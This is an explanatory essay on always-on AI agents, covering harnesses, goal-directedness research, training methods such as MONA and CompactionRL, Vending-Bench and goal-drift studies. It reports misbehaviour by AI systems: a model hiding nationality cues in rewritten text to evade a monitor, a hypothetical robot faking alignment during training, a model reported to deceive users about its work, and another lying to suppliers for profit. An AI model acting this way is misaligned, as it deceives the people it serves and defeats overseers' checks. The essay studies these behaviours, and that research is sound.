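The harness has a small core of fewer than 10,000 lines of Bash, a language for operating a computer through typed commands. The tools, memory and loop are ordinary files that the agent can inspect and change. It could rewrite the code that schedules it, but some program would still have to make the next call to the model.

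### One day of an always-on agent

The example day below is invented, but several of the agent's tasks come from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The user is organising a volunteer event and has told the agent to keep the rota full.

| Time | What started the run | What the agent did | Where the goal came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | A daily timer that the user set in March | Read the calendar and the mail, then sent a summary | The user |
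| 09:12 | An email from a volunteer who can't come on Saturday | Asked Priya to take the shift, then requested a wake-up at 15:00 | The user |
| 11:30 | A timer that the agent's maker set | Found the user's new television on sale for $300 less, then proposed a refund request | The agent, under the maker's instruction to look for ways to help |
| 11:52 | The user's message approving the proposal | Sent the refund request | The agent, with the user's approval |
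| 15:00 | The agent's own request from 09:12 | Found no answer from Priya, then asked Tom | The user |
| 15:20 | An email from Tom accepting the shift | Added Tom to the rota, then told the user | The user |

If each run took three minutes, the agent ran for 18 minutes, or 1.25% of the day. The user wrote to it once, at 11:52, to approve a goal the agent had proposed. The three runs that worked on the user's own request, to fill the rota, all started without the user, so who started a run doesn't reliably show whose goal it served.

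The 15:00 run comes closest to an agent starting itself, because no one had written to the agent and nothing had changed in the outside world. But the agent's request to be woken depended on the volunteer's email and the user's instruction about the rota, and it took effect because the harness had stored the time. The 09:12 run had also saved Priya's name to memory. Without the name, the model at 15:00 would have had to search the sent mail to find out what it was waiting for.

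In the 11:30 run, the agent had permission to read the receipts and the shop's policy on price cuts, but not to apply for the refund. Without that restriction, it would have formed a goal and acted on it before the user knew about either.

### From AutoGPT to the agents of 2026

The basic structure dates back to at least March 2023, when Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a program that called OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a role and up to five goals. In each reply, the model had to write its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command, such as a web search. The program carried out the command, added the result to the context and called the model again. By default, it asked the user to approve each command, but a "continuous" mode removed that step. BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima released at about the same time, had the model write and reorder its own task list,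 so its later goals came from text it had already written.

These agents attracted a lot of attention but rarely finished anything ambitious. They repeated searches, lost track of the goal or kept adding subtasks. They were also expensive. The standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, less than a hundredth of today's largest, and processing a full context cost about $0.24. A task of 50 such calls cost about $12, not including the text the model generated.

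Small improvements in a model's accuracy at each step can make a loop much more likely to complete a long task. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the task about 8% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish it about 78% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the true figures would be higher, but the ability to notice a mistake also depends largely on the model.

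In its November guide, Anthropic attributes the return of always-on agents mostly to better models, which it says more reliably understand what a user wants and check in at the right time. The models are also cheaper, especially on long jobs. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, compared with a 40% saving on typical work. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a reason to credit them, but the savings, at least, can be measured.

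The harnesses improved too. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* states that for many teams, agents became practical when they could build on the software behind Claude Code instead of maintaining their own loop. Osmani describes a similar change in outer loops. Early in 2026, programmers were still writing them by hand, often following Geoff Huntley's "Ralph loop", which in its simplest form gives a coding agent the same prompt repeatedly. Osmani mostly tried these on personal projects, where a failure did little harm, and now largely relies on the built-in commands.

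Models and harnesses changed together, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed to the improvement in results since AutoGPT. The closest we have to a test of a modern model in a 2023 loop is METR's comparison of harnesses, in which the simple defaults did as well as the specialised ones. AutoGPT's continuous mode could already keep going without its user in 2023, but the results were usually poor. Most of the improvement since then therefore probably comes from the models.

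### Dots, Muse and Codex

OpenAI moved towards always-on agents in steps. ChatGPT Pulse, launched in September 2025, did research for users without a new request and presented the results as suggestions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* called it a first step towards assistants that make progress without being asked, and warned that it might give tips for a project the user had already finished. ChatGPT also runs tasks on a schedule or in response to an event. For example, OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a user asking to be told when a package arrives. A task created inside a project can't read the project's files, so it may start on time without the information it needs.

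Dots combine these abilities in one persistent agent. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing dots* (29 September 2026), calls them "always-on agents". They have been available worldwide on the Plus plan since 2 December. A dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer. The user gives it a goal, connects apps and chooses what it may do on its own. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it then works on the goal between conversations, and the user can pause it at any time.

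A dot also looks for things to do that the user hasn't mentioned, which OpenAI calls proactive research (quoted in Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). When the user isn't working with the dot, it uses read-only tools to look through the connected apps. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. The tester presumably wanted to be paid, so this served an existing interest, but the specific goal of sending that invoice came from the model, working under OpenAI's general instruction to be useful.

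The choice of model affects how far users can trust an agent's account of its work. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a news article, reports that OpenAI had just scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. Executives said dots would use the older GPT-6 Astra, which they described as much better aligned. If an agent puts a false report in its outbox, a user who was absent during the run may have no other account to check it against.

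The same news report describes Muse, Meta's free agent for consumers. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so it will have an interest in what the agent buys. When Muse suggests a purchase, users may find it hard to tell whether the suggestion serves their goals or Meta's.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has gained some of the same parts. Its cloud version continues a task while the user's computer is asleep, and its security product can scan a company's code on a schedule and check each new change. In an ordinary conversation, a beta feature from October 2026 uses a model to predict the user's next message after Codex replies, and offers it in the message box. The user can accept the suggestion with the Tab key but still has to send it. The model has then written both the last reply and the next request, and the user only decides to continue. If the harness sent the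 suggestion automatically, the conversation would become an agent loop.

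## Can a model pursue a goal within one turn, and do its goals reach further?

A harness that calls a model repeatedly can't make it use its full ability during each call. If a model used little of its ability to pursue its goals, calling it more often would mostly produce more work below the standard it could reach.

### Separating effort from skill

Everitt and colleagues measured this effort in March and April 2025 by having eight models build towers in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks. The model writes an action, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another, and a program returns the result. No person intervenes, so each task resembles one chat turn with tool calls.

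The researchers' formula for goal-directedness depends on the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities. Nobody can observe that score directly, so they estimate it by splitting each task into subtasks and testing the model on each one separately.

In the Information Gathering task, the model must choose two blocks from a set to build the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model doesn't know their individual heights. It can measure them as often as it likes, and each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Averaging nine measurements of a block cuts the typical error to a third. In the matching subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes the same errors but otherwise does everything right. The simulation adds a recorded error to each block's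 true height, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records the tower's true height.

Suppose the blocks are 10, 8 and 6 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 16 cm on average. The simulated agent sometimes picks the wrong pair and averages 17.6 cm. If the model's towers average 16.8 cm, although it can measure well enough to build taller ones, its goal-directedness is (16.8 − 16) ÷ (17.6 − 16), or 0.5.

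Three other tasks use the same method. Cognitive Effort gives the model the heights of the blocks and asks for two towers as equal in height as possible. There are only 15 ways to split five blocks into two towers, so the task largely tests whether the model actually considers them. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. In the Combined task, the heights are also unknown.

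The eight models included some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but both seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks with unknown heights, although the gap was within the margin of error. Models usually failed by measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when it needed the height to build a tower than when finding the height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The researchers checked whether the longer context explained the drop and found that it didn't.

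A model's skill often did not match its effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when building was part of Plan and Execute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on Plan and Execute but still scored very high for effort, because they made similar mistakes in the subtasks.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that effort is partly a stable trait of a model. Encouragement changed effort only somewhat. In Information Gathering, Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below its estimated ability.

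The method assumes that models perform as well as they can on the subtasks. A model that underperforms there too will get too high a score. Developers also often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block once may be pursuing brevity instead of the goal in the prompt. The researchers left out reasoning models, the kind behind most current agents, because these kept making up the program's replies.

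### Tests on newer models

Later studies cover newer models but address somewhat different questions. In the mazes used by Arghal and colleagues, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. On average, 58% of its mistaken moves would have been right if the map the researchers decoded from its internal activity had been accurate. Those mistakes may simply have come from an inaccurate internal map of the maze.

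However, the decoded map may not drive the model's moves. The moves fitted the real maze slightly better than they fitted the map, and altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change them.

The same model handled intermediate goals well. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. But in mazes with two equally short routes, one passing a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the prompt doesn't fully override this association. If so, training can make a model deviate slightly from its assigned goal even within one task.

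Pursuing a goal well is also different from choosing one well. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and Perszyk, 2026), people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose their own goals while learning a task. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept using it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved alike.

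None of these studies repeats the tower measurements on a 2026 frontier model. GPT-5.4 tended to stop watching early in SentinelBench, which suggests that such models still sometimes stop before finishing, but that benchmark doesn't separate effort from skill.

### Planning the end of a line

A model writes one token at a time, so it could in principle produce a sensible reply without preparing for later words. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether it plans ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it". They found that internal features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model needed either word, whereas a model that improvises would look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed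 the features for "rabbit", the model wrote something different.

Larger models seem to plan ahead more. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests this by changing models' internal features for the rhyme. If a model plans, the change should also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. The paper reports that in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the change altered those words more than ordinary random variation did, but in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it didn't. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion weights.

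Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more cautious. In three families of models, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal activity at the line break, but altering that activity changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, so the information at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

The same caution applies to the plans decoded in the maze study. A decoder using the model's activity from before it began to reason got the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guesses. This is evidence that the activity contains information about later moves, but not that the model uses that information to choose them. At least some models do plan within a reply, though the plans in these experiments cover only a line of verse or a few moves. A reasoning model can also write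 a longer plan into its context and use it when generating later tokens.

### How far ahead training looks

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, defines an episode as the stretch of activity over which training directly pushes the model to do well. An episode may be a single answer, a conversation or a programming task with hundreds of model calls.

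Suppose a model can answer a question fully or leave out the last step. Users rate the full answer 0.9 and leave. They rate the partial answer 0.7, ask about the missing step, and rate the second reply 0.7 as well. If each answer is its own episode, training favours the full answer. It favours the partial answer if the episode covers the whole conversation, because the two ratings add up to 1.4.

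Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise

r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + …

until the episode ends. Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Myopic training keeps only the first term, r(i). A model trained that way on single answers gets no extra reward for bringing the user back.

But a model trained on short episodes may still develop long-term goals, because training rewards behaviour and several goals can produce the same behaviour. A model that aims to inform the user and a model that aims to win the user's trust for some later purpose may both give the full answer. They would then get the same score, so the score doesn't favour the first goal over the second.

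*Scheming AIs* calls goals that extend past the end of the episode "beyond-episode goals". It illustrates the danger with a hypothetical robot from earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training rewards the robot for going to place A, but the robot wants to spend its future at place B. If it goes to B during training, its goal will be changed, so it goes to A until training ends and then heads for B. It behaves perfectly during the episode because of what it wants to do afterwards. The robot would also need to know that it was in training and that its goal was at risk, which a simple model wouldn't know.

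Carlsmith thinks the length of the episode still matters, and that training a model for long tasks makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely. He distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to train a model to work towards distant results, and researchers have since tried both.

### MONA's short horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trained models on one step at a time while keeping them useful for longer tasks. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer judges the action without seeing its results. The model can therefore learn useful early steps, but only those whose usefulness the overseer can recognise.

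One of their experiments used invented loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

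With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described the same teacher's finances more harshly when she was listed as English than when she was listed as Welsh, and the second step used that difference. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions got much worse. With MONA, the first step was not rewarded for the second step's success, and no hidden signal developed. The model did about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

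The rewritten application resembles the notes a persistent agent leaves for its next run. When the reward for a later step also trains the earlier step, a model can learn to include information in its notes that helps it later but that a human reader would miss.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model of training, an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the current ones. Those include the overseer's opinion, so a MONA agent could still learn to make a bad action look good. The protection disappeared when the researchers based approval on the actual outcome of a second, fixed model's loan decision. The model trained on the first step learned to signal to the fixed model instead.

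Farquhar and colleagues also point out that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the model will behave. Models trained to predict the next token write coherent paragraphs, so training on short steps can still produce behaviour that extends over many steps. A model might also have long-term aims as part of a character its developer gave it by other means.

### CompactionRL's longer horizon

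Agents trained with MONA don't learn strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee. Companies that sell agents for day-long jobs instead want training to reward whatever leads to a finished job. Until recently, compaction made this difficult, because training that covers only one context can't reward a good summary for success in later contexts.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) includes the summaries in the episode. The paper's larger model uses a context of 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 remain, the harness prompts the model for a summary, then starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and the two most recent steps. This can happen up to three times, so an attempt can span up to four contexts. A test at the end checks whether the job succeeded, and the reward applies to all the text the model wrote, including the summaries, with no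 separate grade for summary quality.

Training next has to determine how much credit to give each token. A second network, the critic, estimates at every point how well the attempt will turn out. If things go better after a token than the critic estimated, its score, called the advantage, is positive, and training makes that token more likely. Results further in the future count for less.

Li and colleagues calculate advantages separately for each segment, meaning each stretch of work and each summary. Without a correction, this would place the final reward at the end of every segment. An early command would then get credit as if the job had succeeded moments later, when in fact thousands of tokens came between them. They fix this by multiplying each advantage by a further discount:

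corrected advantage = (γλ)^N × advantage within the segment

N is the number of tokens the model writes after that segment ends. The discount per token, γλ, is slightly below 1. The table gives an invented example with γλ = 0.9999.

| Segment | Tokens in it | Tokens after it (N) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch of work | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.55 |
| Summary | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.61 |
| Second stretch of work | 5,000 | 0 | 1 |

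The summary gets some credit, though less than the final work, so the model learns to write summaries that lead to success. The correction is approximate. An exact version would pass the critic's errors back from later segments to earlier ones, so the segments could no longer be processed in parallel.

The method raised the success rate of GLM-4.5-Air, an open Chinese model, from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Without the discount across segments, the model reached 63.0%. When the researchers kept the summaries but didn't train on them, it reached 64.5%, so on this benchmark most of the gain came from learning to work with summaries rather than from learning to write them. Training on the summaries made a bigger difference on a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it raised the success rate from 21.7% to 26.2%. The researchers also report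 using the method in training GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

Rewarding a summary for the final result is imprecise, because a good summary can precede an unrelated failure. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct signal. After each summary, it compares the probabilities the model gives to its next words with those the same model would give with the full history. Training penalises the summary for the difference, and also pushes later actions towards what the model would have done with the full history. On the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the success rate from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 58.2% to 62.8% on a set of difficult research questions. Penalising the summaries alone had little effect.

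Both methods train a model to act in one context for the sake of another. A summary is useful only in later calls, so a model that writes good ones has learned to serve a goal that a later call will pursue. That is close to the incentive MONA was designed to remove. But neither method rewards the model for anything that happens after the task ends.

### Does skill at long tasks bring wanting with it?

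Training models to finish ever longer jobs may make them pursue goals more stubbornly in general. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023) that being able to finish long jobs and pursuing goals stubbornly are nearly the same thing.

The argument is that any long plan runs into obstacles, because the world is large and full of surprises. A system that changed its target at each obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that succeeds must keep returning to the same target. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings or inner states. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

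Soares also claims, with less support, that an AI's target needn't be the one that training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting good food and friends, and invented contraception. An AI trained to finish jobs might likewise pursue things that were only correlated with finishing jobs during training. An attempt to shut it down would then be another obstacle to getting those things.

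Some evidence suggests that these abilities go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores. But better models tend to do better at everything, so this correlation doesn't show that one skill depends on the other. In the tower experiments, which separate effort from skill, more capable models weren't reliably more goal-directed. Those tasks were short, though, and Soares's argument is about long ones.

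The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments on Soares's post that a model can be good at finding ways to reach X without wanting X, since the same model will work on Y if asked how to achieve Y. He accepted that language-model agents already find ways around obstacles, but said that arguments about AI risk also require a want that people can't change by writing a different prompt.

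Another commenter compares the model to a short-sighted employee whose manager cares about the long term. Each hour, the employee does what will please the manager, who then sets the next task. A six-month project can be finished this way without the employee wanting the final result. In an agent, the harness and its prompts would do the manager's job. A third commenter similarly expects most agency to come from loops that tell the model to plan, criticise and try again. Others reply that wanting is a matter of degree, and that adding such a loop makes the whole system want things more, whatever the model is like on its own.

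A different objection is that training rewards the appearance of agency. A model learns to write like people who get things done and to produce answers that raters like. It can do both without choosing words for their effects on the world, just as a chess program can play to win without considering that someone may switch it off after the game.

This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. CompactionRL rewards a model when its code passes the tests, regardless of how goal-directed the transcript sounds. The comparison with the employee has weakened too. The commenter who made it conceded that it would fail if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning rather than from prompts that people wrote and understood. Training across summaries is a step in that direction, because the model now writes much of the text that directs its later calls.

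### If the loop is removed

Everyone in this debate can agree that the volunteer-rota agent does nothing overnight without its harness. But they should disagree about how its model behaves in a single chat, for example when a user pastes in the half-filled rota and asks only for the spelling to be corrected.

If the agency came from the harness, the model should correct the spelling and stop. If the user then asks for help cancelling the event, it should help just as readily. If training rewarded only the appearance of agency, the model's behaviour should depend on how the text is written. It might sound determined when the prompt describes a determined organiser, and cut corners wherever a reader wouldn't notice.

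Soares's definition predicts less than it seems to, because it applies to whatever system overcomes the obstacles, which may be the model and harness together. If so, the wanting could disappear when the loop is removed. A stronger claim is that training on long jobs builds the wanting into the weights. If that is right, traces of it should survive without the loop. The model might keep returning to the empty Saturday shift, offer to write to volunteers, or plan the cancellation less well than it planned the event. The same unrequested aims should also reappear in a different harness.

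So far, the experiments support the first view on where goals come from. The models worked on the towers and mazes they were given and were only slightly drawn to anything else, such as the useless key. How hard a model tries depends less on its instructions. The ranking of models by effort held across tasks, and encouragement closed only part of the gap, so a model probably carries much of its persistence, or lack of it, into any harness.

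Some of what a model learns in a loop also seems to depend on that loop. After CompactionRL training, GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% when it could use summaries. In a single context of 160,000 tokens, it scored 61.8%, only slightly above the 59.5% it scored in that setting before training. The single context allowed less total text, which may explain part of the difference, and the model was still running in an agent loop. But if the training had given the model a general drive to finish jobs, it should have kept more of the gain without summaries.

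## How well do agents hold a goal over a long run?

Suppose the volunteer-rota agent has run for a month and Saturday's shift is still empty. It may have written to an old email address every day, which would be a failure of ability. Or its goal may have changed, so that after dozens of complaints from volunteers about its messages, it started trying to avoid bothering them. These problems need different remedies. A more capable model would probably find the right address, but if the goal had changed, added capability would help the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

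Benchmarks for long runs usually record only the result. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. To detect a change of goal, researchers have to give the agent another goal it could pursue and see which one it pursues.

### How small errors add up

Even an agent whose goal never changes will usually fail a long enough task if any mistake ruins the result, as in the earlier 50-step example. With n steps and a probability p of getting each one right, its chance of success is

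P(success) = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 1,000-step task 37% of the time and a 5,000-step task only 0.7% of the time. Someone who saw only the longer task's results might wrongly conclude that the agent kept abandoning the task.

The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, one step in 10,000 does lasting damage, and the chance of completing 5,000 steps rises to 61%. A model that made a tenth as many mistakes and fixed none of them would have the same chance.

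The formula also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. But mistakes stay in the context, where the model reads them again, so one can lead to another until the agent does nothing useful. We can allow for this by having the agent switch between working and being stuck. If b is the chance per step of getting stuck and c is the chance per step of getting free again, then over a very long run the share of steps on which the agent works is

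c ÷ (b + c)

If an agent has a 0.001 chance of getting stuck at each working step (b) and a 0.01 chance of recovering at each stuck step (c), it works 91% of the time over a long run. If c is 0.0001 instead, it works only 9% of the time, even though it is no more likely to get stuck at any working step. Shorter runs would vary widely, because one might get stuck at step 50 and another not at all.

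### Breakdowns in a vending business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests models on a very long job made of simple steps. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a simulated vending machine. It finds wholesalers through web search, orders from them by email, and sends a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, the weather and the date.

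In each call the agent gets the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it can save notes outside the context. If it replies without using a tool, the harness prompts it to continue its mission. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844, though in only 67 simulated days. In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and worked out that sales rose at weekends, which the person never noticed. In its worst run, it sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model had some runs that went off course like this.

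Most of these breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent sent its helper to fill the machine on the morning of that date. The goods arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. The agent only had to check again later, but the models often treated the error as a crisis.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. When the harness sent reminders, it replied that "the business is dead". The worst run of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, started with the same mistake about a delivery. Later, the model began to write that it would advance to the next day, but did not make the tool request needed to do so. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.

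o3-mini's messages still described the next step of the job, so its failure looks like one of ability. Sonnet's run is harder to classify. It began with a factual mistake, but by the end nothing the model did was aimed at making a profit, so the goal had not persisted. No competing goal had drawn it away. It had wrongly concluded that the business no longer existed, and a failure of ability had led it to drop the goal.

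The simple formula also leaves out late recoveries. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed, and did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. It then began writing a story about its own despair, in which the agent listlessly checked its inbox. Around message 1,081, it worked out from the date on an email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It then had the machine filled and made some sales.

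A full context doesn't seem to explain the breakdowns. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its context filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the context filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.167. Nine averages from such uneven runs are too few to rule out a moderate link. But GPT-4o mini did worse when the researchers gave it more of its history, which suggests that running out of context was not the main problem.

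Removing the daily fee didn't increase GPT-4o mini's sales either. The model seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. With no fee to cover, it apparently did less to earn money, although its assigned goal hadn't changed.

### A full year in Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, covers a simulated year in 3,000 to 6,000 messages and scores agents on their final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. Agents have better tools for notes and reminders than in the earlier version.

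GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 (±$1,074). In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

The best models seem to have overcome the breakdowns of early 2025. In the original benchmark, every model used its tools less as the run went on, especially after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the top models now use them at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra's narrow error margin supports this. The leaderboard averages five runs, and if even one had collapsed to around $500, the margin would have been at least three times as wide.

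A large gap in ability remains. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's result. The estimate is rough because nobody has demonstrated it by playing the full year. An agent that trades steadily for a year and makes a quarter of the possible money has probably kept its goal but bargained badly or stocked the wrong products.

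A low score can also result from what a model believes about its situation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th after suspecting all year that it was in a test. It remembered details of the original paper and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Keeping the goal has dangers too. GPT-6 Sol did much better, but it lied to suppliers to increase its profit.

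### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year.

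A 27-hour time horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 27 hours, not to how long the model can run. The model may finish such a task much faster than a person, or keep running long after a person would have finished. A persistent agent can also run for months while doing very little work. The twelve checks in the three-day ticket example would take a person only a few minutes in total.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, distinguishes the number of steps a task needs from the amount of text a model can read at once (its context window) and from what the system remembers between sessions. For example, a model with a small context window can get through a long task by using compaction.

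The time horizon also depends on the success rate required. If failures occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, as in the simple formula, a model that completed half of 27-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting about 9 hours and 99% of tasks lasting about 23 minutes. These figures are only a guide, because real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Still, someone who leaves an agent alone overnight may care more about the length of task it can finish 99% of the time than about the length it can finish half the time.

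The time horizon also doesn't measure how well a model holds a goal. A model that completes a long software task clearly kept working on it long enough to finish. But we don't know what it would have done if, halfway through, someone had repeatedly emailed it to urge it to work on something else. When a model fails, we can't tell from the score alone whether it lacked the skill or stopped pursuing the goal.

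### Tempting an agent away from its goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents for goal drift by having each one manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. Each step represented three months. The agent received new prices and a budget, then bought or sold stocks. One group of stocks suited low emissions and the other suited high profits, so the agent couldn't serve both goals with the same money.

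The researchers then pressured the agent with news of rival funds' success, emails from dissatisfied investors and unrelated technical questions. None of these included an instruction to change its goal, but once the agent had begun to depart from that goal, it also received articles praising its new strategy.

To measure drift, the researchers compared each agent's purchases with those of the same model in a run without pressure:

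drift through action = share of budget spent on the assigned goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

Suppose a model told to lower emissions spends 90% of its budget on suitable stocks when it isn't under pressure and 65% when it is. Its drift is the difference, 0.25. Taking the difference removes mistakes the model would make anyway, such as misreading a company's emissions. It doesn't remove every failure of ability, because a model may also make more mistakes when its context is full of distractions.

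The researchers tested four models in 30-step runs, each repeated with 20 random variations. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned to lower emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those assigned to maximise profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller models in the profit version. Telling agents that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should completely ignore the other sharply reduced drift in every model, especially the more capable ones.

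Some of this drift may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction. A human manager told to maximise profits might also adjust the strategy after hearing from worried investors. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers train models to value. An agent that gives way to such a message may be following a goal from its training instead of the one in its prompt.

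A harder test required the agent to switch goals by itself. The researchers prompted it to pursue profits until the fund met a target, then return to its real goal of lowering emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. In this test they also measured drift through inaction, which is the share of the final portfolio still in the wrong stocks minus the share in the run without pressure.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept the goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Even after 64 steps of pursuing profits, it bought the right stocks and sold all but a few of the wrong ones. Its drift through action was zero in all 240 runs of this kind. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

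Drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through action, and an unsold stock may just be an oversight. But when the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, GPT-4o mini gave something close to the profit goal in most runs, while Sonnet never did. So oversight alone doesn't explain GPT-4o mini's failure. Its answer doesn't prove it had an inner profit goal, though, because it could have inferred that goal from the record of its own trades.

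### Copying past actions

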